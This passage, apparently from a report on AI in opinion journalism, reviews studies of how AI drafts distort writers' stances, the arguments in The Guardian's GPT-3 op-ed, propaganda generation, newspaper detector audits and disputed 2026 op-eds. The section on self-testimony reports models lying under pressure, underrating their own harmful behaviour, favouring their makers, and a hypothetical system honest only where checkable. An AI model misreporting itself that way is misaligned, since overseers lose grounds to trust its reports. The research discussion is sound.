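Röttger and colleagues asked the writers the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, and found that the AI text made readers' impressions less accurate. The writers' own explanations do give some support to the idea that the AI version could be more faithful, since many people write badly about things they believe strongly, and a fluent paragraph might convey their conviction better than they can.

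AI raised the apparent confidence of hesitant writers by more than the average. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, compared with 2.6 points for those at the 90th percentile. An op-ed by someone with real doubts is therefore more likely to need editing to restore them.

### Why writers leave the text alone

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, offers one explanation for the light editing. It describes writers shifting from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Agreeing with a suggestion is much easier than forming an opinion. A person who thinks a policy is probably a good idea, with reservations, may agree with each sentence of a paragraph that praises it and not notice that the paragraph leaves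 out their reservations. People spent about 250 seconds on an essay with suggestions, only slightly less than the 269 seconds they spent without them.

Röttger's writers had an advantage over these participants because they had set out their own reasons before seeing any AI text, but they still left most of that text unchanged.

Even people who are trying to sound like themselves tend to stop editing AI drafts before the text matches their own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. According to software that compares writing styles, the edits moved the drafts towards each person's own style but left them closer to AI text than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants nevertheless thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as their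 unaided writing did, so a writer's own judgement is weak evidence that an edited draft sounds like them.

Röttger and colleagues repeated the exercise with 669 new writers to test whether warnings would help. Some writers had to acknowledge, before editing and again before choosing a version, a warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and the writers seem less open to changing their views. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs, and none of the warnings tested reliably changed this rate or the preference for AI text. With 154 to 185 writers in each warning group, the experiment could have missed an increase in editing of about five percentage points, but it would have detected a large one.

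This is odd, because the writers in the main study disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. They rated its acceptability at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for seeming clearer. They may accept some distortion to get clearer prose, or they may believe the warning in general but not see the problem in the paragraph they are reading. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

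### Reducing the distortion before editing

If writers won't make the corrections, the model might be able to. Röttger and colleagues first added a 113-word instruction telling the model not to distort the writer's position. Apparent extremity rose by 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

They then automated the selection of drafts by training two models. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and the other used a writer's bullet points to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. For each request, the system generated several candidates and picked the one whose predicted stance best matched the writer's. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 49% of the time, down from 59%. The usual AI text had also made writers seem more confident,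 clear and knowledgeable, which they welcomed, and the selected paragraphs weakened these effects.

The AI text also shifted readers' impressions less when the model had more of the writer's own text. Averaged over 20 scales, the shift was 10.5 points when the model had received only the 0-to-100 rating. Bullet points, which a busy contributor might well give a chatbot, barely reduced it, to 10.2. The shift fell to 6.0 when the model had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to improve it, and to 4.8 when the instruction was to rewrite it.

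A model can change the argument of a complete human draft even when asked to correct only the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, arguing for or against self-driving cars in a form that could run as an op-ed in a local newspaper. In one condition, the models were asked to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. After Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the essay concluded that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason but kept a version of the conclusion, which no longer follows, and it removed "perhaps".

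Abdulhai and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict Röttger's, in which writers came across as more extreme. In their experiment on money and happiness, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access to it. But Röttger's models always received some statement of the writer's position, while Abdulhai's participants could simply ask for an essay on an open question. They also chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have used it more. The evidence that AI text exaggerates a stated opinion therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it makes opinions neutral.

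Correcting an opinion that AI has exaggerated may make the text less persuasive. In June 2026 Röttger and colleagues measured the views of 7,996 readers before and after they read some of the paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinion 1.41 points further on a 0-to-100 scale than the human ones. The advantage was 2.87 points when the AI version gave a very different impression of the writer from the original, but it was not significant when the two impressions were similar. Some of this difference may be due to poor human paragraphs, since those were the ones where AI changed impressions most. Still, an author who restores her own doubts and qualifications will probably persuade slightly fewer people.

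### Longer articles and more demanding editors

All these figures come from short texts. Röttger's models usually wrote 100 to 150 words, and the propaganda articles were at most about 300, while a New York Times guest essay has 800 to 1,200. Suppose an op-ed consists of eight paragraphs of 125 words, and its author would want to change each with a probability of 23%, independently of the others. The chance that she would change at least one is

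1 − 0.77⁸ ≈ 88%

The true figure is probably lower, because some people edit a lot and others never do. But an editing rate for single paragraphs isn't the share of whole op-eds that need editing. A long article can also contradict itself or repeat a point, as The Guardian's composite did, and a test of single paragraphs won't detect that.

The participants were paid volunteers, and their names did not appear on the text. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people with more at stake may examine AI text more carefully and edit it more. A columnist who expects hostile letters, for example, has more reason than a survey participant to look for overstated sentences.

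Professional writers who were paid to find faults edited far more. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 2024) hired 18 of them to improve 1,057 paragraphs written by models of that time, mostly fiction with some travel, food and personal writing. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and the writers made about eight edits in each. The most common reasons were awkward wording, poor sentence structure, unnecessary explanation and clichés. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours, or about seven minutes each. At that rate, editing 1,000 words would take about 35 minutes, without fact-checking.

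Text from newer models may need less editing, and an op-ed does not have to meet the standards of literary fiction. The amount of editing also depends on the editor. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two about six. The writers made an average of 2.4 edits even to paragraphs they had rated 10 out of 10 before editing.

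## Which arguments models choose when asked to reassure or persuade

An editor can fix an awkward sentence in seconds but may have to cut an argument that doesn't support the thesis. The Next Web noticed "a few logical fallacies" in The Guardian's GPT-3 op-ed on the day it was published. Hinton and Wagemans, who study argumentation, later examined each of the op-ed's arguments and found only one acceptable.

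### How Hinton and Wagemans tested the op-ed

They first rewrote each argument in a standard form, "conclusion, because premise", and classified it by what connects the premise to the conclusion, which they call the lever. In an argument from authority, for example, the lever is that the person cited is a reliable authority on the claim.

Each argument then had to pass three tests. For relevance, the conclusion had to bear on the subject and add something to the premise. For reasoning, the premise had to be acceptable and the lever had to hold. For language, the words had to be clear and keep the same meaning throughout, among other requirements. A single clear failure was enough to reject an argument.

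Nine of the op-ed's 17 paragraphs seemed to contain an argument. The rest were unsupported assertions, questions, or text written by the people who set the task. Hinton and Wagemans set aside two passages that argued against the thesis and two that repeated other arguments, and published full evaluations of the remaining five.

| Type of argument | Conclusion | Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
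| Criterion | Humans do not have to worry | They have nothing to fear | Rejected as circular |
| Similarity | AI needs attention | Any other living thing needs attention | Rejected because AI is not like living things in this respect |
| Definition | I am a servant of humans | I only do what humans program me to do | Accepted |
| Authority | This article contributes to the debate about AI | An American reader said so | Rejected because the reader is no authority |
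| Equality | Robots should have rights | Humans have rights | Rejected as off topic and unclear |

The argument from criterion comes at the end of a paragraph in which GPT-3 promises to sit in the background while humans go on hating and fighting each other. GPT-3 argues that humans need not worry because they have nothing to fear. That is a good reason not to worry, but it is also what the op-ed was supposed to establish, so the conclusion adds nothing to the premise.

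The premise of the argument from similarity is false if taken literally, since most organisms survive without anyone paying attention to them. Hinton and Wagemans therefore read it as a claim about creatures with emotional needs, then reject the comparison because, they say, an AI cannot have emotions. This is probably the most debatable step in their analysis, since whether an AI can have emotions is disputed. Even if the comparison held, the argument would not have reassured anyone, because an AI that needed attention could still be dangerous.

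Hinton and Wagemans are generous to GPT-3's argument from authority. The reader GPT-3 invented usually disagrees with its views but finds its writing entertaining, and never mentions a contribution to any debate, so the argument's premise is false even within GPT-3's own story.

The argument from equality does better on reasoning. Some legal systems have extended rights to animals, so robots would not have to be identical to people to deserve some rights. But the argument fails on relevance, because the task was to explain why people should not fear AI, and on language, because the author is a robot but uses "we" and "us" to mean humans. Hinton and Wagemans think this mistake marks the text as non-human more than any other. They would accept a reworded version of the argument in a debate about robot rights. In this op-ed, though, the claim that robots are just like us also weakens the case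 against fearing AI, because GPT-3 has already described humans as hating and fighting each other.

### The argument that passed

Hinton and Wagemans accepted the argument from definition because software ultimately does what its programming makes it do, and anything that only follows another's instructions can fairly be called a servant. To reassure readers, however, the argument needs a further step:

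1. AI only does what humans program it to do.
2. Therefore AI is a servant of humans.
3. Therefore humans have nothing to fear from AI.

The op-ed never argues for the step from 2 to 3, and Hinton and Wagemans point out that the word "humans" changes meaning between them. In the second line it means the people who control the system, and in the third it means everyone. A servant can hurt other people on its master's orders, and Hinton and Wagemans suggest that a human writer would perhaps have avoided an argument with such an obvious objection.

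The first line is also weaker than their verdict implies. They acknowledge that the results of programming are not fully predictable but still treat the premise as true. GPT-3's developers did not write rules for what it should say about AI. Its output depends on its parameters, and the developers could not tell from these what it would do. A sceptical reader could reasonably reject the premise of the op-ed's one acceptable argument.

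The arguments also conflict. The article presents GPT-3's servitude as a reason for trust, but four paragraphs later it argues against forced labour for robots. Hinton and Wagemans assessed each premise and conclusion separately, so this contradiction counts against neither argument. Their method doesn't yet cover consistency across a whole article, which an editor would certainly care about.

### What one article can establish

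Hinton and Wagemans infer that very few of the arguments in the raw output were relevant, because the editors had already cut a good deal of irrelevant writing from the eight drafts. That seems likely, but the editors were choosing for variety, so they may also have cut sound arguments that were dull. One acceptable argument out of five is weak evidence about GPT-3 in general. Even if the five were a random sample of its arguments, the true share of acceptable ones could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

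Hinton and Wagemans also did not compare machine texts with human ones, though they recommend doing so in future work. Newspaper columns contain circular arguments and cite weak authorities too.

Hinton and Wagemans conclude that GPT-3's arguments are unlikely to persuade, but they did not test this on readers. In Goldstein's experiment, GPT-3's propaganda persuaded many people, although one draft gave three incompatible death rates. Hinton and Wagemans's analysis is therefore better evidence of the arguments' quality than of their persuasiveness.

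They also proposed building their questions into text generators, so that a model could reject its own weak arguments. De Wynter and Yuan (2025) cast doubt on whether models of that period could do this in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of debating rules and had it debate people on subjects the people chose. Participants rated its persuasive skills at 3.8 out of 5. Human annotators and four other models then scored the arguments in the transcripts and picked winners. The humans' choice of winner matched their own scores 73% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the models.

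De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can debate convincingly without understanding the debate. But their human annotators also often disagreed about who had won, so part of the problem may be that there was no clear winner. Current models are much stronger and may well be better judges.

### A machine vouching for itself

Readers can assess an argument without knowing who made it, by checking the premise and the lever, but to accept testimony they have to take the speaker's word. The op-ed's promise that AI will not destroy humans is testimony, and so is "Believe me". People wrote both in the prompt, so strictly speaking they were the staff's testimony about a machine. If GPT-3 had generated the promise itself after being told to reassure readers, how much should it change a reader's mind?

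Probability theory gives a way to answer this:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | AI is harmless) / P(statement | AI is dangerous)

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is harmless, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a harmless system told to write a reassuring op-ed would do so 99% of the time, and a dangerous one 98% of the time. Reading the op-ed should then raise the odds only to about 4.04 to 1, or 80.2%. If a dangerous system would write it only 10% of the time, the same op-ed would raise the figure to about 97.5%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the statement would appear if it were false, and a prompt that dictates the conclusion makes it appear almost every time, whether or not it is true.

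Newer models also argue for whichever side they are given. In a November 2025 experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) had four chatbots argue with Americans about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants, each taking the side its participant opposed. A model declined its assigned side in only one conversation. A current model might be more reluctant to make false promises about itself than to argue about wages, but GPT-3 in 2020 had no training to make it reluctant.

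In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) argues that a machine's statement about itself is evidence of the state it reports only if the statement refers to that machine and depends on that state. Similarly, a person's remark that it is raining is evidence of rain because the rain is one of the reasons for the remark.

The op-ed meets neither condition. Its "I" is supposed to be artificial intelligence in general, but it also has American readers and sometimes counts itself among humans, so it doesn't clearly refer to GPT-3. The promise also depended on the prompt, because GPT-3 would have continued the same opening in much the same way whatever its dispositions were.

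Asking a neutral question, such as "Are you dangerous?", removes the influence of the prompt but not that of training. Šekrst traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small models. The standard denial, that the model is only an AI and is not conscious, was almost absent from the huge body of text used in the first stage of training but common in the small set of example conversations that developers chose for a later stage. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

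The same reasoning should apply to statements about safety, although Šekrst did not study them and her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. It also applies to threatening statements. If a user coaxes a model into playing a villain and it says it wants to destroy humanity, that is no better evidence than GPT-3's promise.

### Do models know how they behave?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They measured how often nine models did things such as lying under pressure, misusing a tool, or abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rate in each situation. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means perfect correlation and 0 means none.

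| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

When the models had only a description, their answers about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the test questions helped, but a model did no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little special information about the model itself. The three most advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones.

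The models also tended to err in their own favour. For harmful behaviours, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any subject. This kind of bias is particularly bad when a model's statements about itself are used as evidence that it is safe.

AI companies also have an interest in what their models say. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies, and found that some models played down their own maker's controversies more than other companies'. The bias was too slight to notice in ordinary use and showed up only in statistical tests. Some companies' models did not show it, so training does not inevitably produce it.

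### What would give the testimony weight

A machine's self-reports can have some value. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes that they should be accurate and share a cause with the behaviour they describe. The researchers trained an open model to have certain preferences and stopped the training at different points. This gave them pairs of models that had learned the same task, only one of which faithfully described what it had learned. They traced part of the difference to the models' internal workings. It therefore seems possible, at least for simple preferences, to distinguish a report that reflects the behaviour from one that only happens to match it.

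A model's promise that it is harmless would be credible only if the model gave the same answer to friendly, hostile and neutral questions. Many current models would struggle with this. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing only the framing changed what models, including Claude Opus 4.5, reported about themselves. The model would also need a record of accurate predictions about its own behaviour, including unflattering ones, in tests that evaluators could check. Finally, its developers would have to show that they had not simply trained it to give that answer.

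Most of the reassurance would then come from the tests. The model's own claims would add something only about untested situations, which is where people would most like to rely on them. A good record of honesty is less helpful there than it seems, because a dangerous system that could tell which of its claims people could check might be honest about those and lie about the rest. Evidence from inside the model, of the kind that *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looks for, could be more useful because it does not depend entirely on the model's answers.

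If a model told to reassure readers instead wrote that it had deleted a user's files, an investigator could look for the missing files. Such a confession may be more useful than a promise because it would give the investigator a lead, even if nobody trusted the model.

### The arguments that newer models choose

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of The Guardian's brief with a recent model. The closest evidence is in *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The study gave five current models the questions from 195 debates that The New York Times had run on its website, then compared their essays with 1,039 short responses by the original human contributors.

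The models mostly made the same arguments. Within a debate, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification, or about suburban life and the futility of trying to control it.

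Because some debates had more contributors than others, Kim and colleagues calculated how often an argument would look unique in a sample of fixed size. If a group has n arguments, and d of the others match a particular one, the chance that a sample of m containing that argument includes no match is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments in the group. For either of the two writers who agreed about cleanliness, in a sample of five from nine, it is 35/70, or one half.

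The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates the difference between people and models. The newspaper invited the human contributors, and an editor putting together a debate has good reason to invite people who disagree. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's drafts to one representative argument, which hides variation between drafts. When they asked for a varied set of essays, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Even then, each model found only about half of the distinct arguments the human writers had made and often missed the more unusual ones.

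Models also supported their arguments differently from human writers. Humans more often named a specific case, such as the failure to prepare for Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models tended to use general statements that begin with phrases like "Research indicates", and proposals that few people would object to. They took a strong position in 63.4% of essays on yes-or-no questions, compared with 76.1% for humans. They also moved sooner from supporting a claim to proposing a solution.

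Kim and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may favour safe, widely accepted arguments. They tested two reward models of the kind used in such training. When human essays on the same question differed in how common their argument was, one reward model favoured the more common argument in 75% of debates and the other in 67%. These results fit the explanation but do not show that such training caused the models in the study to converge.

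Newer models also seem to leave fewer premises unstated. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) found this when comparing human arguments with ones written mostly by GPT-5 and its successors. Excerpts from New York Times columns were longer than the machine arguments but contained fewer premises, which the researchers attribute to rhetoric. Stating more of the premises is an advantage of machine text, because it makes them easier for an editor to check.

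A current model given The Guardian's brief would therefore probably stay on the subject and correctly state whether it was a robot. It might argue that AI is safe with proper oversight, cite research in general terms, and end by recommending regulation. The result would depend heavily on whether the model already leaned toward the assigned side. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, a model without instructions leaned toward the view that feminism had not gone far enough. It argued for that view coherently and with evidence when told to, but tended to hedge and change the subject when told to argue that feminism had gone too far.

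### When the request is for propaganda

The instruction affects a model's choice of arguments as much as the topic does. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) took the theses of 1,000 news articles and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to write a persuasive article in the style of propaganda on each. All three models are now old. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise propaganda and particular rhetorical techniques, and compared the models' articles with human-written propaganda.

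The classifier labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama. All three models used more emotionally loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to national or group feeling than the human propagandists did. GPT-4o also appealed to fear four times as often as the human propagandists did. Llama and Mistral used much less name-calling than the humans, and GPT-4o used about as much, possibly because developers train models more consistently to avoid insults than to avoid alarming language.

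Some of these differences may come from the classifiers. The classifier for group feeling flagged phrases such as "our state" regardless of context, even when the writer was saying they were safe after an earthquake and praying for the state. The prompt also explicitly asked for propaganda, so the results partly reflect what the models treat as typical of it. Goldstein's GPT-3 prompts contained real propaganda articles as examples, which is closer to what a campaign would do.

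Four other models, GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request. The first three are made by OpenAI, as is GPT-4o, which complied. Adding an instruction not to produce propaganda had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Retraining was more effective for Llama. After Jose and colleagues trained it to prefer neutral articles over propagandistic ones on the same thesis, the share of its output classified as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%. But anyone can download the original Llama, so the retraining only limits people who use the retrained version.

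Models told simply to persuade are less strident. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. Chatbots told only to persuade appealed more to fairness, rights and other values, while those told to use information cited more sources and figures. Participants' opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and less where it rebutted the participant or hedged. These correlations don't establish cause, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call only after the participant has started to agree.

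### How the language differs

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of human and machine persuasion more systematically. Its collection, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 machine-written texts in six languages. The human-written source texts were news passages, diplomats' posts on X and arguments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four models paraphrased each persuasive text, rewrote it once to be more persuasive and once to be subtler, and wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary.

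For 1,500 English originals, the researchers measured 196 features of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. They expressed each difference as

d = average of (machine value − human value) / standard deviation of those differences

The standard deviation measures how much the difference varies from one pair of texts to the next. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote from a summary, d was 1.41 for the share of distinct content words (those that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs). If the differences follow a bell curve, the machine text had the higher share in about 92% of pairs.

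The texts written from summaries may have used more varied content words partly because they were shorter, averaging 65 words compared with 72 for the originals, and short texts repeat fewer words. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 Mini's paraphrases also used more varied content words, and paraphrases were longer on average than the originals. Machine texts generally also had fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and fewer inverted sentences. Modzelewski and colleagues did not compare non-persuasive texts in the same way, so these differences may be features of AI writing in general.

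Models used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "worst", when told to be more persuasive. When told to be subtle, they used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. Texts written from a summary often gave the reader orders.

The subtle versions were much harder for models to recognise as persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues asked models to sort persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones and scored them with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect sorting. On the news passages, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 for human texts, 0.90 for texts written from a summary and 0.40 for the subtle rewrites. Calling every text persuasive would score 0.67, only slightly below the result for human texts.

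The loaded language that Jose and colleagues found is therefore partly a result of how they worded their prompts. A campaign that wants its articles to pass as ordinary opinion can add one sentence to the prompt asking for less loaded language.

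## What opinion pages have published

An editor can ask that an opinion article be readable, that it be accurate, and that its named author stand behind it, which means holding the opinion, approving the text and answering for its mistakes. An editor can judge readability by reading the article, but has to check accuracy against outside sources and can't tell from the text whether the author stands behind it.

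An article can meet one of these standards and fail another, as GPT-3's readable but inaccurate draft about drones did. Several newspapers also forbid contributors to use AI, so even an accurate, readable article that its author fully believes can break their rules.

### An audit of American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used the detector Pangram to examine 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. They also ran it on 44,803 opinion pieces that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between August 2022 and September 2025.

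Pangram divides a text into segments and estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote each one. It then labels the whole article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. "Mixed" means some segments look clearly human-written and others clearly machine-written.

In the first collection, Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, or about 9% in all. The share of AI text was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at the rest.

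The three leading papers had little AI text in their news articles but considerably more in their opinion pieces. These are the shares that Pangram labelled as AI-generated or mixed in the summer of 2025:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| The New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 4.56% | 0.71% |

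On average, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. The ratio was ten to one at the Post but less than two to one at the Times.

Few of these opinion pieces seem to have come entirely from a machine. The 4.56% amounts to about 156 of 3,420 pieces. Pangram labelled 86.5% of those 156 as mixed and the other 21 or so as AI-generated. Those 21 are 0.6% of everything the three opinion sections published that summer.

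AI text rose from 0.1% of opinion pieces in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the 219 authors with at least one flagged piece were occasional contributors. Rates were highest among politicians, executives and scientists, and below 0.5% among veteran columnists. Russell and colleagues suggest that guests lack a newsroom's support and established editing process. Columnists also write for a living, so a model is less useful to them, and they risk more if readers stop recognising their style.

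The mixed label covers very different ways of working. An author might write half of the article and have a model write the rest, or write all of it and have a model rephrase the weaker paragraphs. Some of the AI text may come from someone other than the author. Russell and colleagues found a news article in the Calexico Chronicle that Pangram labelled as human-written, although it contained an apparently machine-written quotation that a source had probably sent to the reporter. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a mathematics professor's op-ed on falling standards that a detector flagged as partly AI-assisted. The professor said she had used AI only to edit.

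### How far to trust the detector

All these figures depend on Pangram, and two of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, are from the company that sells it. The most useful check uses opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out. Almost none of them can contain AI text, so nearly all of Pangram's flags there are mistakes. It flagged 5 of 5,029, a false-positive rate of 0.10% (margin of error 0.04% to 0.23%).

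At that rate, only three or four of the 156 opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 would be mistakes. False positives could matter more for the news articles, because 0.10% is a seventh of 0.71%. But if the same rate applied to both, removing the mistakes would make the gap between opinion and news wider:

(4.56 − 0.10) / (0.71 − 0.10) ≈ 7.3

The check covers only how people wrote before chatbots were common, and some may since have picked up phrases from the AI text they read. It also doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Russell and colleagues ran a second commercial detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the news articles. It agreed with Pangram on 98% of the articles Pangram labelled human-written, but on only 78% of those Pangram labelled AI-generated. The researchers think much of the disagreement comes from how each detector treats mixed text.

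It seems fairly certain that opinion pages print some AI text, that guest writers supply most of it, and that the amount is rising. The exact percentages are less certain.

### Fabricated claims and missing disclosures

Russell and colleagues checked the accuracy of 100 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Typical examples were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

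The ratio of 8.2 is imprecise because the human group had only five such articles, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 20. Part of the difference may also be due to the newspapers, because AI text is more common in small local papers, which may have fewer people to check articles, including those written by humans.

The 41% comes from a check of news articles that Pangram estimated were written entirely by a model, so it shouldn't be applied to op-eds. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and machine writing and appeared in papers with more resources for checking. The figure does show that many newspapers print machine-written text without correcting it.

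Readers seldom learn that a model was involved. Authors disclosed using AI in only seven of 200 flagged articles sampled from different newspapers. Most of the 200 were not opinion pieces, but Russell and colleagues report that AI use in opinion pieces is also almost never disclosed.

The extreme case is the Argonaut, which Russell and colleagues identified as an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters.

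### Guest columns in August 2026

A year later, Albergotti ran only guest columns through Pangram, using 310 from a month of the same three newspapers. It labelled ten as AI and found some AI text in another 40, about 16% in total. The Post published 17 of the 50 and the Times apparently 12, which leaves 21 for the Journal.

The 16% covers only guest pieces, whereas the 4.56% for 2025 also includes staff columnists, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI use more than tripled. If guests wrote half of the opinion pieces in 2025 and all of the AI text, about 9% of guest pieces would have contained some, and the rise to 16% would be less than a doubling. Changes to Pangram between the two counts could also explain part of the rise.

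Albergotti was surprised that the number was so low. He guesses that most contributors avoid AI because it writes poorly and they fear embarrassment. The rules probably matter too, since the Times and the Post prohibit AI drafting. But contributors who break the rules have reason to hide it, and a thoroughly rewritten AI draft may get past the detector. So the count is better evidence of how much recognisable AI text the papers print than of how many contributors use AI.

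One of the ten was by Santiago Schnell, provost of Dartmouth College, who wrote in the Post about universities' efforts to stop students cheating with AI. Pangram scored his column as 100% AI. Schnell said the essay came from his own thinking and he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. According to The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026), he later said that AI made his writing more efficient but was no substitute for his own judgement or authorship.

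Schnell may be right about the detector, which would cast doubt on the 100% score, but his objection doesn't address whether he followed the Post's policy. Guests must confirm that they have not used AI to create or manipulate a submission, and refining arguments with ChatGPT, as he says he did, seems to count as such use.

### The disputed articles of 2026

Six cases from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how differently newspapers treat such articles. In the table, "no known error" means only that press reports on the case mention none, not that anyone has checked the article.

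| Author and newspaper | Readable prose | Accurate content | Author stands behind it | Newspaper's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Druckenmiller, The Wall Street Journal | Met, though wooden | No known error | Met | Defended it |
| Ricardo Hausmann, Financial Times | Disputed | No known error | Probably met | Added a note |
| Jonathan Alpert, The New York Times (denies using AI) | Met | No known error | Met, on his account | No comment to Futurism |
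| Mario Voigt, Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung | Met | Apparently failed | Unclear | Deleted it |
| Karsten Wildberger, Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung | Met | No known error | Unclear | Took it offline |
| Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, Tagesspiegel | Met | No known error | Failed | Took several columns offline |

Most disputes over these articles were about authorship. Readability caused the least trouble, as expected, since an editor had accepted them all.

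### Druckenmiller and the ghostwriters

Druckenmiller's op-ed, "Let the Bond Market Speak", ran on 24 August. It criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market to hold down the government's borrowing costs. The attack drew extra attention because the two men had worked together under the investor George Soros. A day later Druckenmiller told a reporter that of course he had used AI, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

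Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) picks out typical AI phrasing in Druckenmiller's article, such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management", but reports that readers in finance paid more attention to the substance. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, joked that using AI made the insult to Bessent worse, because Druckenmiller hadn't even wasted his time on it. Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, thought the dispute lost some of its power once Druckenmiller admitted using AI.

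Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion section, stood by the op-ed. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reported for The Washington Post that the Journal said Druckenmiller had not violated its policies. Gigot explained his position in a column quoted by Roush (2026) in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. His own staff may not let AI draft anything, he says, because readers need to know that they are not handing their ideas or prose to a machine. He argues that outside contributors are different because they are not professional writers and readers want their expertise. He also asks how different using AI to streamline an essay is from employing speechwriters, as many politicians and chief executives already do.

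The comparison with ghostwriting has some force. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) points out that junior staff or public relations firms have long written op-eds for well-known people. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, opposes AI commentary but concedes that many op-eds, like major political speeches, are not really the work of the person named. He describes a ghostwriter as talking with the person who will sign the article and giving them the final say.

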